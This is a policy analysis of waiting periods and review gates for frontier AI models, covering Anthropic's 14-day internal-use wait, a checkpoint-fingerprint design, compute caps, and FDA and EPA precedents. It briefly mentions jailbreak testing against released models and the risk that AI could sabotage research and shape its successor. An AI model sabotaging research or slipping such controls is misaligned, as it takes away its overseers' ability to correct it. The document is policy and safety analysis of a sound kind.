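| When it came | After public release | Between partner access and public release |
| Length | 18 days | 12 days |
| What ended it | Letter from the Commerce secretary | Administration's approval |

Both holds were shorter than 30 days, but the order's window would not have covered either. The window ends when partners get the model, and GPT-5.6 was already with partners and Fable 5 was already on sale. The administration had also not yet written the framework. Even if the window had applied, neither company could have insisted on release at day 30, because the order gives them no enforceable right.

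The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order's bar on licensing. That is a fair political criticism, but legally the clause covers only section 3 of the order, and the Commerce Department was using a different power. It is hard to say exactly which power, because the government has not published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's account that the directive cited "national security authorities".

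### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but that the White House would not disclose what the final version contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classified the benchmarks and the coverage threshold but not the framework itself, which observers had expected to read.

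On 4 August the White House went over the framework's text with companies it had invited, but it had no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders still could not learn, among other things, whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, a question that allies' testing had raised in May. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

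Semafor pointed out that companies without a briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not seen. Smaller developers complained, and Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A large company that commented on the draft can plan its release around the review, while a small one may not learn that its model is covered until it asks or an official calls.

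Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test of hacking skill could show attackers which techniques work and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. Publishing the dates, the terms of access and how a review ends would not create these risks. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

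Public information about the government's other reviews has shrunk too. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. Anthropic's system cards had included at least summaries of CAISI's findings on earlier Claude models. If CAISI stops publishing and neither the NSA nor CISA publishes anything, outsiders will have to rely on developers for any account of what the government found.

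### Release at officials' discretion

The two holds in June differed from both completion gates and time gates. Neither had a published minimum length or a published list of work to finish, and each ended when officials agreed that it should.

This is as circular as the standard for safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The main difference is that the decision is made by officials, who do not profit from the release, instead of by the company. That is a real advantage, but officials may want other things from the company. Without published criteria, nobody can tell whether a hold ended because the model had become safer or because the company had made a concession on something else.

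Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, gives hypothetical examples of what this would permit. An administration could name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own because the president's family had invested in it. He acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that legitimate and illegitimate holds would look the same from outside. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so suspicion was likely whatever the reasons for the controls.

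Conner also argues that the Anthropic case made OpenAI's cooperation less than voluntary, since the request came two weeks after the controls. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, likewise concluded that the order had in practice set up an involuntary approval system. The timing supports them, but OpenAI said it cooperated because a limited preview was the strongest path to a broad launch. Both explanations could be true, since a company can hold that view because it fears the alternative.

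Discretion would let officials act on a problem that surfaced three days after launch, when the model would already have cleared a 30-day wait or completed its evaluation. They could also end a hold as soon as they were satisfied. Governments will probably always want this power for emergencies.

Reviewing releases routinely against an unpublished standard gives developers little reason to do more safety work. If the standard were published, a developer could run the test in advance and fix what fails, but without it the useful preparation is to stay on good terms with the officials. The dispute over Fable 5 is an example. By Anthropic's account, no company could release a model if any known way around its safeguards was enough to stop it. Officials did not stop every model, so they either used a narrower standard or applied that one selectively, and outsiders cannot check which.

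There is still little evidence that discretion is a lasting system, because both holds date from the weeks before the framework existed. The framework may have replaced officials' judgment with fixed steps, or it may only have put their discretion in writing. The Next Web takes the second view, describing the classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and 30-day preview as a gate that companies cannot evaluate or challenge. That claim goes beyond what anyone can know about an unpublished document, though secrecy does make a challenge hard.

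### Proposals that would require a pass

Several proposals would replace the voluntary window and officials' discretion with a test that a model must pass. Third Way proposes mandatory vetting that would bar the public release of models that fail. Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with up to 30 days' access to a model. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would also require a satisfactory result before release.

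Hassabis's 30-day period is as long as the order's, but it has a different effect if a model must pass review before release. Under the order, reviewers lose their chance to influence anything on day 30. If a pass is required, someone has to decide what happens when the review is unfinished by then. If the model can be released by default, a developer can gain by answering the reviewers' questions slowly. If it stays barred, the reviewers can take as long as they like while the developer waits. American merger law addresses this problem by letting an investigation extend a fixed waiting period.

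Anthropic had just lost its best product to a government order, yet it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process was set in statute and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Officials would keep their discretion in emergencies but have to explain their decisions.

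Any of these would need Congress. In a separate article, Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. So the bar on licensing in section 3(c) gave up a power the president probably did not have on his own authority.

Requiring a pass would shift the bargaining from the number of days to the pass mark. The jailbreak dispute shows that the mark could be specific. For example, a rule might bar release if skilled testers can find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests within 100 hours of work. The version of GPT-5.5 that the AI Security Institute first tested would have failed, because the testers found such a jailbreak in six hours. Fable 5's result would have depended on whether the institute was allowed to continue the attack it had begun. Five testers can put in 100 hours in two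 and a half days, so the test would fit within the 30 days, and even within the 14 that some companies wanted. Fixing what the testers found and testing again could take much longer.

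## Anthropic's 14-day wait and the proposal for 60 to 90 days

Even with a pass mark for public release, a developer could still use the model inside the company, including to build the next one. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This is the purest time gate in AI so far, because the wait ends after 14 days regardless of what Anthropic has learned about the model.

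### The terms

Amodei called the wait an experiment and "a first small step towards a speed limit" (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic can therefore shorten or drop the wait. The company may also lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

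Safety and security staff may use the model from the first day, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay. This exception is useful for security work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and it used its models to find many of them.

Amodei proposes an industry-wide legal wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The table compares both versions with a design that annawang published on LessWrong about three weeks earlier.

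| | Anthropic's commitment | Amodei's proposed law | annawang's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 |
| Start of the clock | End of training | End of training | Filing of a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor |
| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Families with a checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait |
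| What the developer may not do | Use the model in research to improve future models | Use the model to improve future frontier models | Use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing |

Anthropic's commitment does not cover public release. Read literally, it would let Anthropic sell a new model on the day training ended, and a customer at a rival company could then use it for AI research before Anthropic's own researchers did. This is unlikely for now because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, but the company could resume releases while keeping the 14-day wait.

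The commitment also lets Anthropic's staff use the model for work unrelated to AI research, which may be an advantage. The serious failures of Claude Mythos Preview were discovered when many employees used it on real work. Drafting a contract with a new model, for example, produces some evidence about how it behaves and does little to speed up its successor. Under annawang's stricter rule, the developer would have to wait for that evidence.

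### Why Amodei wants a clock

Amodei's target is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He includes work that companies have done for years, such as using models to write data-filtering code and speed up the calculations their chips perform. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human involved or able to understand the process. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

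A law against dangerous uses of AI in research would need to distinguish them from acceptable ones, and a list of forbidden tasks would be hard to write. Amodei's proposal would instead let AI help with any part of the research once 60 or 90 days have passed since the company finished training the model.

He compares the wait to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction without necessarily stopping it. A better model speeds up AI research, which produces the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research again. The faster this loop runs, the more effect a fixed wait has on it. A 60-day-old model is half a generation behind if a company builds a better model every 120 days, and two generations behind if it builds one every 30 days.

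Slowing the loop is meant to let safety work catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the announcement, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow down and "make wise use of the time we gain". The wait only slows the loop, and how anyone uses the time depends on other decisions.

A fixed wait also avoids some arguments about risk, because officials have to judge which models are significantly more capable but not whether each one is safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models but expects each use of that power to involve contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

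### A design that an auditor could check

The rule annawang prefers would bar a developer from using any checkpoint, except for safety testing, until X calendar days after filing the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, and it stays the same unless at least one weight changes. The auditor can therefore confirm later which version the developer registered, and when, without holding a copy of the model.

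A legislature would set X at 10 to start and might later raise it to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find. Some of these problems appear only when many copies work together, when a task runs for a long time or when the model remembers earlier work.

Each checkpoint has its own waiting period. A developer cannot start the count on an early checkpoint and then switch to the finished model, because the two have different fingerprints. Since the versions must be identical, no one has to decide whether they are similar enough.

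That strictness can delay a repair when testing finds a flaw. Suppose X is 10, testers find a flaw on day 8, and the developer registers a repaired version on day 9. The developer may use the flawed version from day 10 but the repaired one only from day 19. A careful company would wait the extra nine days, but a company in a race might use the flawed version.

The rule covers a whole family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Comparing against that model prevents a developer from avoiding the rule through many small improvements. Suppose "substantially" means more than 10 points on some test, and after one model completes its wait, the developer produces a series of models, each 3 points better than the one before. The fourth is 12 points ahead of the model that waited, so it has to wait too. If the rule compared each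 model only with its predecessor, none of them would have to wait.

The scheme exempts harmless models by setting a minimum level of capability. The developer first judges whether a model qualifies, and pays a penalty if that judgment later turns out to be wrong. annawang doesn't specify the size of the penalty, which matters a lot because 90 days of early use might be worth more than a modest fine to a company in a close race.

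In an emergency, the auditor may authorise early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, such as harm from one model that a newly patched one could stop. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes the permission within a set number of days. These limits would prevent a developer from using one incident to get early use of a whole family of models, or from calling a rival's lead an emergency.

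The developer may continue to train a checkpoint's own weights during the wait. annawang considered blocking training of the next checkpoint too, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, because each one would stop the work. Researchers would also keep inventing better methods during the stoppage, so capability would jump when training resumed.

Developers increasingly use models to write and grade the tasks they train models on, so a regulator would have to decide whether a checkpoint that writes its own training tasks is still in training or is already doing AI research.

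### Ways to game a clock

annawang expects developers to test each checkpoint during the wait, but an auditor cannot tell from a fingerprint and a date whether they did. A developer could file a fingerprint every few days, test none of the checkpoints, and always have one whose wait had just ended.

Anthropic's 14-day wait starts "after training", which gives the company more room to choose the start date than annawang's proposal does, because training has no sharp end. If the final stage of reinforcement learning takes three weeks and the developer counts from the end of the previous stage, the wait is over before the model is ready to use. Anthropic has given no sign that it will count this way, but an outsider could not easily tell if it did unless the company published the dates or let evaluators check them. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly an employee's access, would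 be well placed to check, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them.

The exceptions are another way around the wait. Anthropic's commitment covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, and a researcher's aim is hard to audit. A tool that detects errors in long training runs may help both safety staff and the people building the next model. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also more useful.

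A stricter test classifies work by its effects instead. In the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. They wrote this definition for a limit on computing power, but it would suit a waiting period equally well. They concede that it has many edge cases.

They also propose that a company pick about 30 projects it has classed as something other than capability research, at random in proportion to the computing power each uses, and publish descriptions of them. If 10% of the computing power in this category really goes to capability research, the chance that at least one of those projects appears among the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the share is 2%, the chance is about 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the project from its description, so small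 abuses of the exception would often go unnoticed.

annawang's narrower exception, for safety testing only, is easier to police. An auditor who finds a new checkpoint writing training code has found a violation, whatever the code was for. The price is that defenders of the company's own systems would lose the use of its best model for up to 90 days.

Even a good exception works only if someone can tell which model did the work. The fingerprint shows when a checkpoint existed, but not whether a researcher used it on day 3 of the waiting period. Dean and Larsen's scheme would also help with this. For each piece of internal work, companies would log the model, the user, the data and any research jobs the work started, and an outside auditor would verify the resulting accounts. They discuss using these logs to check waiting periods as well as computing limits.

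A developer can also comply fully and lose little by continuing to use the model it already has. Anthropic released a new model every 42 days on average between June and September 2026. If its researchers received models at the same pace, their best model would be between 0 and 42 days old without a wait, and between 14 and 56 days old with a 14-day wait. The 14-day wait would leave them one generation behind a third of the time. Under a 60-day wait, they would always be one or two generations behind.

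### How much time a wait buys

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's most recent model of takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development, to estimate the effect of this last problem. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They say the delays are small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

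Lifland used modelling from the same project for two earlier milestones. One is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The other is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
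| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. He also generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and that a company would keep up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff. Amodei's versions of the waits cover only models that advance the frontier or are significantly more capable, so the real delay could be shorter. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

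It may seem odd that a 60-day wait produces a delay of more than 60 days, or that the delay is not far longer, given how many models a company builds during takeoff. A much simpler calculation than the project's shows why both are true. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model that does it, and that capability would double every 180 days with no wait. Capability C then grows by r × C each day, where r is about 0.00385. With a wait of L days, researchers must use the model from L days earlier, so growth on day t is r × C(t − L). This growth settles at a steady daily rate g, which satisfies

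g = r × e^(−gL).

For a 60-day wait, g is about 83% of r. Research continues more slowly, so the delay keeps growing over the whole period. The table shows how much longer capability takes to double three times, reaching eight times its starting level.

| Wait | Capability doubles every | Extra time to grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | None |
| 14 days | 189 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 218 days | 114 days |
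| 90 days | 235 days | 164 days |
| 270 days | 322 days | 426 days |

The inputs are invented, so the similarity to Gould and Bostock's results is not evidence for them. A wait slows progress less than in this example if people still do much of the research, and more if AI progress accelerates faster than a steady doubling.

Amodei has argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not gain that much time. In the simple calculation, a delay of more than a year requires a wait of about nine months. The AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of that length in August, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Under that proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it perhaps nine months earlier.

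### Limits on research computing

The AI Futures Project has also worked out an alternative that doesn't hold back any particular model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%, while raising the share that serves customers from 19% to 51% and the share for research that does not advance capabilities from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the explosive stage of AI progress by a year.

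That is nearly three times the 126 days from a 60-day wait and about ten times the 37 days from a 14-day wait. But the gap comes mostly from the numbers each side chose, since a 15% cap is a severe cut and 60 days is a short wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two members of the project, compared the policies themselves. They judged caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better, but said they might change their minds.

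They would ideally combine the wait with a cap, because a cap slows research immediately by reducing researchers' computing power, while a wait brings longer-term benefits. On the first day of a 60-day wait, researchers still have the model they used the day before, so nothing changes until a better one appears. The wait's effect grows as models improve faster and a 60-day-old model falls further behind.

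Both policies require someone to classify a company's work. Under a cap, the obvious ways to cheat are to label capability research as something else and to run it on computers outside the audited total. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies want to evade, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A company under a wait has little reason to hide computing power, but it has the same reason to mislabel its research if the wait exempts safety research.

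Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed a different rule in November, with no fixed waiting period. Companies could use only publicly released models for their own research, which would also keep the public from falling far behind their internal models. Under this rule, Anthropic's pause on general releases would stop its researchers from using any new model until the company was satisfied with its filters. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow progress enough by itself. A company might also satisfy it with a token release priced so high that almost nobody would buy it.

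### Whether slowing down is enough

Waiting still slows AI research and has some benefits even if a company does nothing with the time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note that making companies use older models for research delays the point at which AI could sabotage that research and shape the next model to suit itself. Governments and other companies also get more time to prepare.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also lengthens the period of exposure at each level of capability.

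Suppose, as a simplified example, that takeoff would last 18 months and that a 60-day wait stretches it by 126 days, to about 22 months. If every month carries some risk of catastrophe, the longer takeoff has 23% more time in which things can go wrong. The wait lowers the total risk only if it cuts the average monthly risk by more than about 19%. An idle wait, in which nobody learns anything, would raise the total risk. If the danger instead lies almost entirely in the moment when superintelligence arrives, the length of takeoff matters much less, and the wait helps only to the extent that people are better prepared by then.

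Gan's results suggest that the safety work matters more than the delay. In a case where full-speed development leads to catastrophe 75% of the time, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the figure to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. Gan calculated these figures from chosen inputs, and the regulator in the model may delay each capability only by a limited time. The results are therefore weak evidence about a slowdown of many years, which the AI Futures Project thinks is necessary to make the risk very small.

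Neither Amodei's 14-day wait nor the longer one annawang proposed moves any computing power to safety research. During the 14 days, Anthropic's capability researchers can keep working at full capacity with the previous model. Anthropic has separately moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. These transfers probably add more to the safety work done during the wait than the wait itself does.

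Häggström rejects the whole approach. In an earlier post he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. After the November essay he revised the proposed speed to 85 km/h. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and nothing advances during each wait, Anthropic's commitment adds 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant the assumption that nothing advances to be generous. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long because it assumes that researchers keep working with the older model during the wait.

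Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei supports a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one unless competitors do too. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally, and he wants Anthropic to stop altogether. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

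The effect of a longer wait by Anthropic alone depends on how close its rivals are. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a 60-day wait could use up most of any lead Anthropic had, and it could slow the arrival of superintelligence only if Anthropic would have got there first. A national law would similarly reduce the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

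## Drugs and chemicals, where US law replaced a clock with a required decision

US law once let companies start selling a new drug or industrial chemical a fixed number of days after notifying the government, unless officials intervened. Congress changed the law for drugs in 1962 and for chemicals in 2016 to keep each new product off the market until officials make a decision about it.

### The 60-day clock for drugs

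The U.S. Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company that wanted to sell a new drug to file an application with full reports of its safety tests, a list of ingredients and a description of how it would make the drug. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

The application took effect on the 60th day after filing. Officials could postpone that date until as late as day 180 to give themselves more time. They could also refuse the application, after offering the company a hearing, on broad grounds, including that the tests failed to show the drug was safe or that officials had too little information to tell. The 60 days were therefore both a time gate, since the company could not sell the drug any earlier, and a review deadline with release by default, since the company could then sell it even if nobody had applied the safety standard.

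Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. She recalled in an oral history published by the FDA that a company could put its drug on the market if reviewers had no objection or forgot that the 60 days had passed. Staff feared that someone would be "asleep at the switch", so a reminder went out on the 59th day of every application. Kelsey understood that a drug had once reached the market because reviewers missed the deadline. The agency had about a dozen medical officers reviewing applications, some of them half-time.

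### How Kelsey held thalidomide

On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug had been a popular sleeping pill in West Germany since 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Warsh (2018) writes that the FDA regarded the application as routine because Merrell included glowing reports from Europe. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application because she was their newest reviewer and they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

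Kelsey found that many of the doctors' reports in the application were closer to testimonials than to studies. The chemist working with her found mistakes in Merrell's translations from German. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so the fact that large doses did not harm them might prove little. On 10 November, the 59th day, Kelsey neither approved nor refused the drug but told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found more gaps, and the cycle repeated.

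| Date | Days since filing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 1960 | 0 | Merrell files its application |
| 10 November 1960 | 59 | Kelsey calls it incomplete |
| 11 November 1960 | 60 | Merrell could have started selling without that letter |
| 31 December 1960 | 110 | A British doctor reports nerve damage in patients |
| 11 March 1961 | 180 | Last day to which officials could formally have postponed the original application |
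| 30 November 1961 | 444 | Merrell reports that the German maker is withdrawing the drug |
| 8 March 1962 | 542 | Merrell withdraws its application |

A doctor's letter to the *British Medical Journal* described the nerve damage as a painful tingling in the hands and feet. Kelsey read it early in 1961 and asked Merrell for more evidence of safety. She and her colleagues reasoned that a drug that could harm an adult within months might also harm a fetus during a nine-month pregnancy. Merrell had studied use only in late pregnancy. It agreed to put a warning on the label but was unwilling to carry out a new study.

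Kelsey said her objections to thalidomide were theoretical and rested largely on the absence of evidence that it was safe. She did not foresee that it would cause children to be born with missing or shortened limbs. Her objections were still enough to keep the drug off the American market while it was on sale in more than 20 countries, as UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts.

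Under their formal powers to postpone, officials could have delayed the original application only until March 1961, more than eight months before the news from Germany. Refusing it outright would have meant offering Merrell a hearing when they had no proof of serious harm. Declaring the application incomplete was easier, though a reviewer had to find specific faults in each new filing and put up with the company's complaints. Merrell's representative phoned repeatedly and told Kelsey that the company wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, its best season. A more compliant reviewer could have let the deadline pass without breaking any rule.

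The hold on sales also left a large gap, because the 1938 act exempted drugs that qualified experts were investigating. Merrell had distributed thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, but its application named only 30 or 40 investigators. The company had told some of the others that the drug was nearly approved and that they need not bother much with records. In December 1961, Merrell sent its first warning only to the named investigators. The FDA obtained the full list in April 1962, after Merrell had withdrawn the application. Officials eventually identified about 17 affected children born in the United States, and about half of their mothers had received the drug there.

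### Approval before sale

The recall drew the attention of a *Washington Post* reporter, and Kelsey remembered that a five- or six-year fight over drug law then suddenly ended. Congress passed the Drug Amendments of 1962 in October. A company now needed FDA approval to sell a new drug, and it had to show, with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that the drug worked.

Congress kept a deadline, giving the FDA 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve an application or offer a hearing on whether it can be approved. But if the agency does neither, the drug stays off the market, so a slow or distracted reviewer no longer releases a dangerous drug by accident. A company that submits a poor application also now has a reason to improve it.

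The amendments also dealt with the gap Merrell had used. Officials could require a company to submit its animal studies and other early tests before giving a drug to any patient. Doctors running trials had to agree to supervise patients themselves and, in most cases, to obtain consent. In an emergency, the government could suspend an approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, whereas under the 1938 act it had to offer the hearing first. According to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, the agency also gained greater access to companies' production records.

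The new system was slower. Thalidomide's application filled four volumes, each about the size of a city phone book, while Kelsey said that later applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes. By 1991 the average review took 33 months, more than five times the 180 days in the law, according to figures in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Harmful drugs stayed off the market during those months, but so did drugs that would have helped people. The harm from delaying a helpful drug is harder to see than the harm from approving a dangerous one, because nobody can identify the patients whom the delayed drug would have saved.

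### What happened when drug reviewers got deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency set itself deadlines. The average review fell to 19 months by 2001, though it is hard to say how much of this came from the deadlines, because the fees also paid for more staff. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

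These deadlines were weaker than the one in the 1938 act. KFF Health News notes that no law required the FDA to meet them. If the agency missed one, the drug did not automatically go on sale, and it could meet one by rejecting the application. Even so, a reviewer who has doubts as the deadline approaches may approve a drug that another month of questions would have stopped.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They first showed that approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared how often drugs had problems after going on sale, depending on whether the FDA approved them in the last two months before a deadline or at any other time.

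| Later problem | Odds ratio as first published | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for other drugs. If 2% of other drugs were later withdrawn, for example, about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. But the confidence interval is wide, and the second figure could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 36%. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a few more or fewer would change the result a lot.

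The FDA disputed the finding, and the researchers had to correct errors in their data, though they stood by their main conclusion. The published ratios therefore suggest that the direction of the effect may be right, but they are not a reliable measure of its size.

Difficult applications, rather than rushed reviews, could also explain the pattern. If reviewers settle the easy applications early, those left near the deadline will be difficult, and difficult drugs may cause more trouble however carefully anyone reviews them. The clustering of approvals shows that the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions, but it is less certain whether they also made those decisions worse. A cautious designer would still avoid putting a reviewer in a position where approval is the only way to meet the deadline, for example by allowing a short extension when the reviewer can name an unanswered question.

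### The 90-day clock for chemicals

Congress set a similar clock for industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, and could start production 90 days later unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

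The EPA made a formal risk finding on only around 20% of the chemicals it received notices for, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review and allowed them onto the market. Dropping a chemical could be a sensible decision to spend time on more worrying ones, so this was not quite the failure that Kelsey's colleagues feared. But the EPA did not have to state that a dropped chemical was safe, which meant outsiders could not easily distinguish chemicals that reviewers had found harmless from ones they knew very little about.

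In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production begins. If the agency finds a possible risk, or has too little information, it must issue an order that restricts the chemical or requires more testing. The EPA still has a 90-day deadline, but a company can no longer start production just because the deadline has passed.

### How often the EPA met the 90 days

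The GAO published how long the EPA took to review ordinary notices, counting only the reviews it finished. The 2016 figures begin on 22 June, when the new law took effect, and the 2022 figures end in May.

| Year | Within 90 days | 91 to 180 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
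| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The table leaves out reviews that the EPA had not finished, so it probably understates the delays. The agency mainly blamed a shortage of staff. Its workload had grown about fivefold because it was making a finding on every notice instead of one in five, while its budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level until 2022. The GAO also blamed poor workforce planning, a criticism the EPA called overstated.

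Under the same law, the EPA reviewed notices for microbes, such as engineered bacteria that make industrial products, much faster. In every year the GAO examined, the EPA decided on between 62% and 97% of these notices within 90 days. There were only about 160 of them, compared with roughly 1,200 for ordinary chemicals, and they may have raised simpler questions. This suggests that a required decision doesn't have to be slow if the reviewers can handle the number of cases.

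The deadline has done little to speed up the rest, partly because the EPA faces so few consequences for missing it. The law lets the agency extend a review by up to 90 days if it publishes its reasons, which a court can then examine. Between the change in the law and early 2023, the EPA used this power only once, during a government shutdown. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that the agency instead often gets the applicant's permission to take longer. Applicants have an obvious reason to agree, since the same reviewers will decide what restrictions to impose. Since December 2024 a company has been able to suspend the review informally for 30 days at a time, up from 15, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

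The EPA also has some control over when the 90 days begin. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that the review period starts only after staff are satisfied that a notice is complete. Under the 1938 act, reviewers such as Kelsey could use a similar check to keep a drug off the market. The 2016 law keeps a new chemical off the market by default, so the EPA's check mainly affects whether the agency appears to be on time.

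### The queue

At the start of April 2025 the EPA had 427 notices under review. In the previous six months it had received 84 and finished 72. At that rate, clearing the queue would take about three years even if no more notices arrived.

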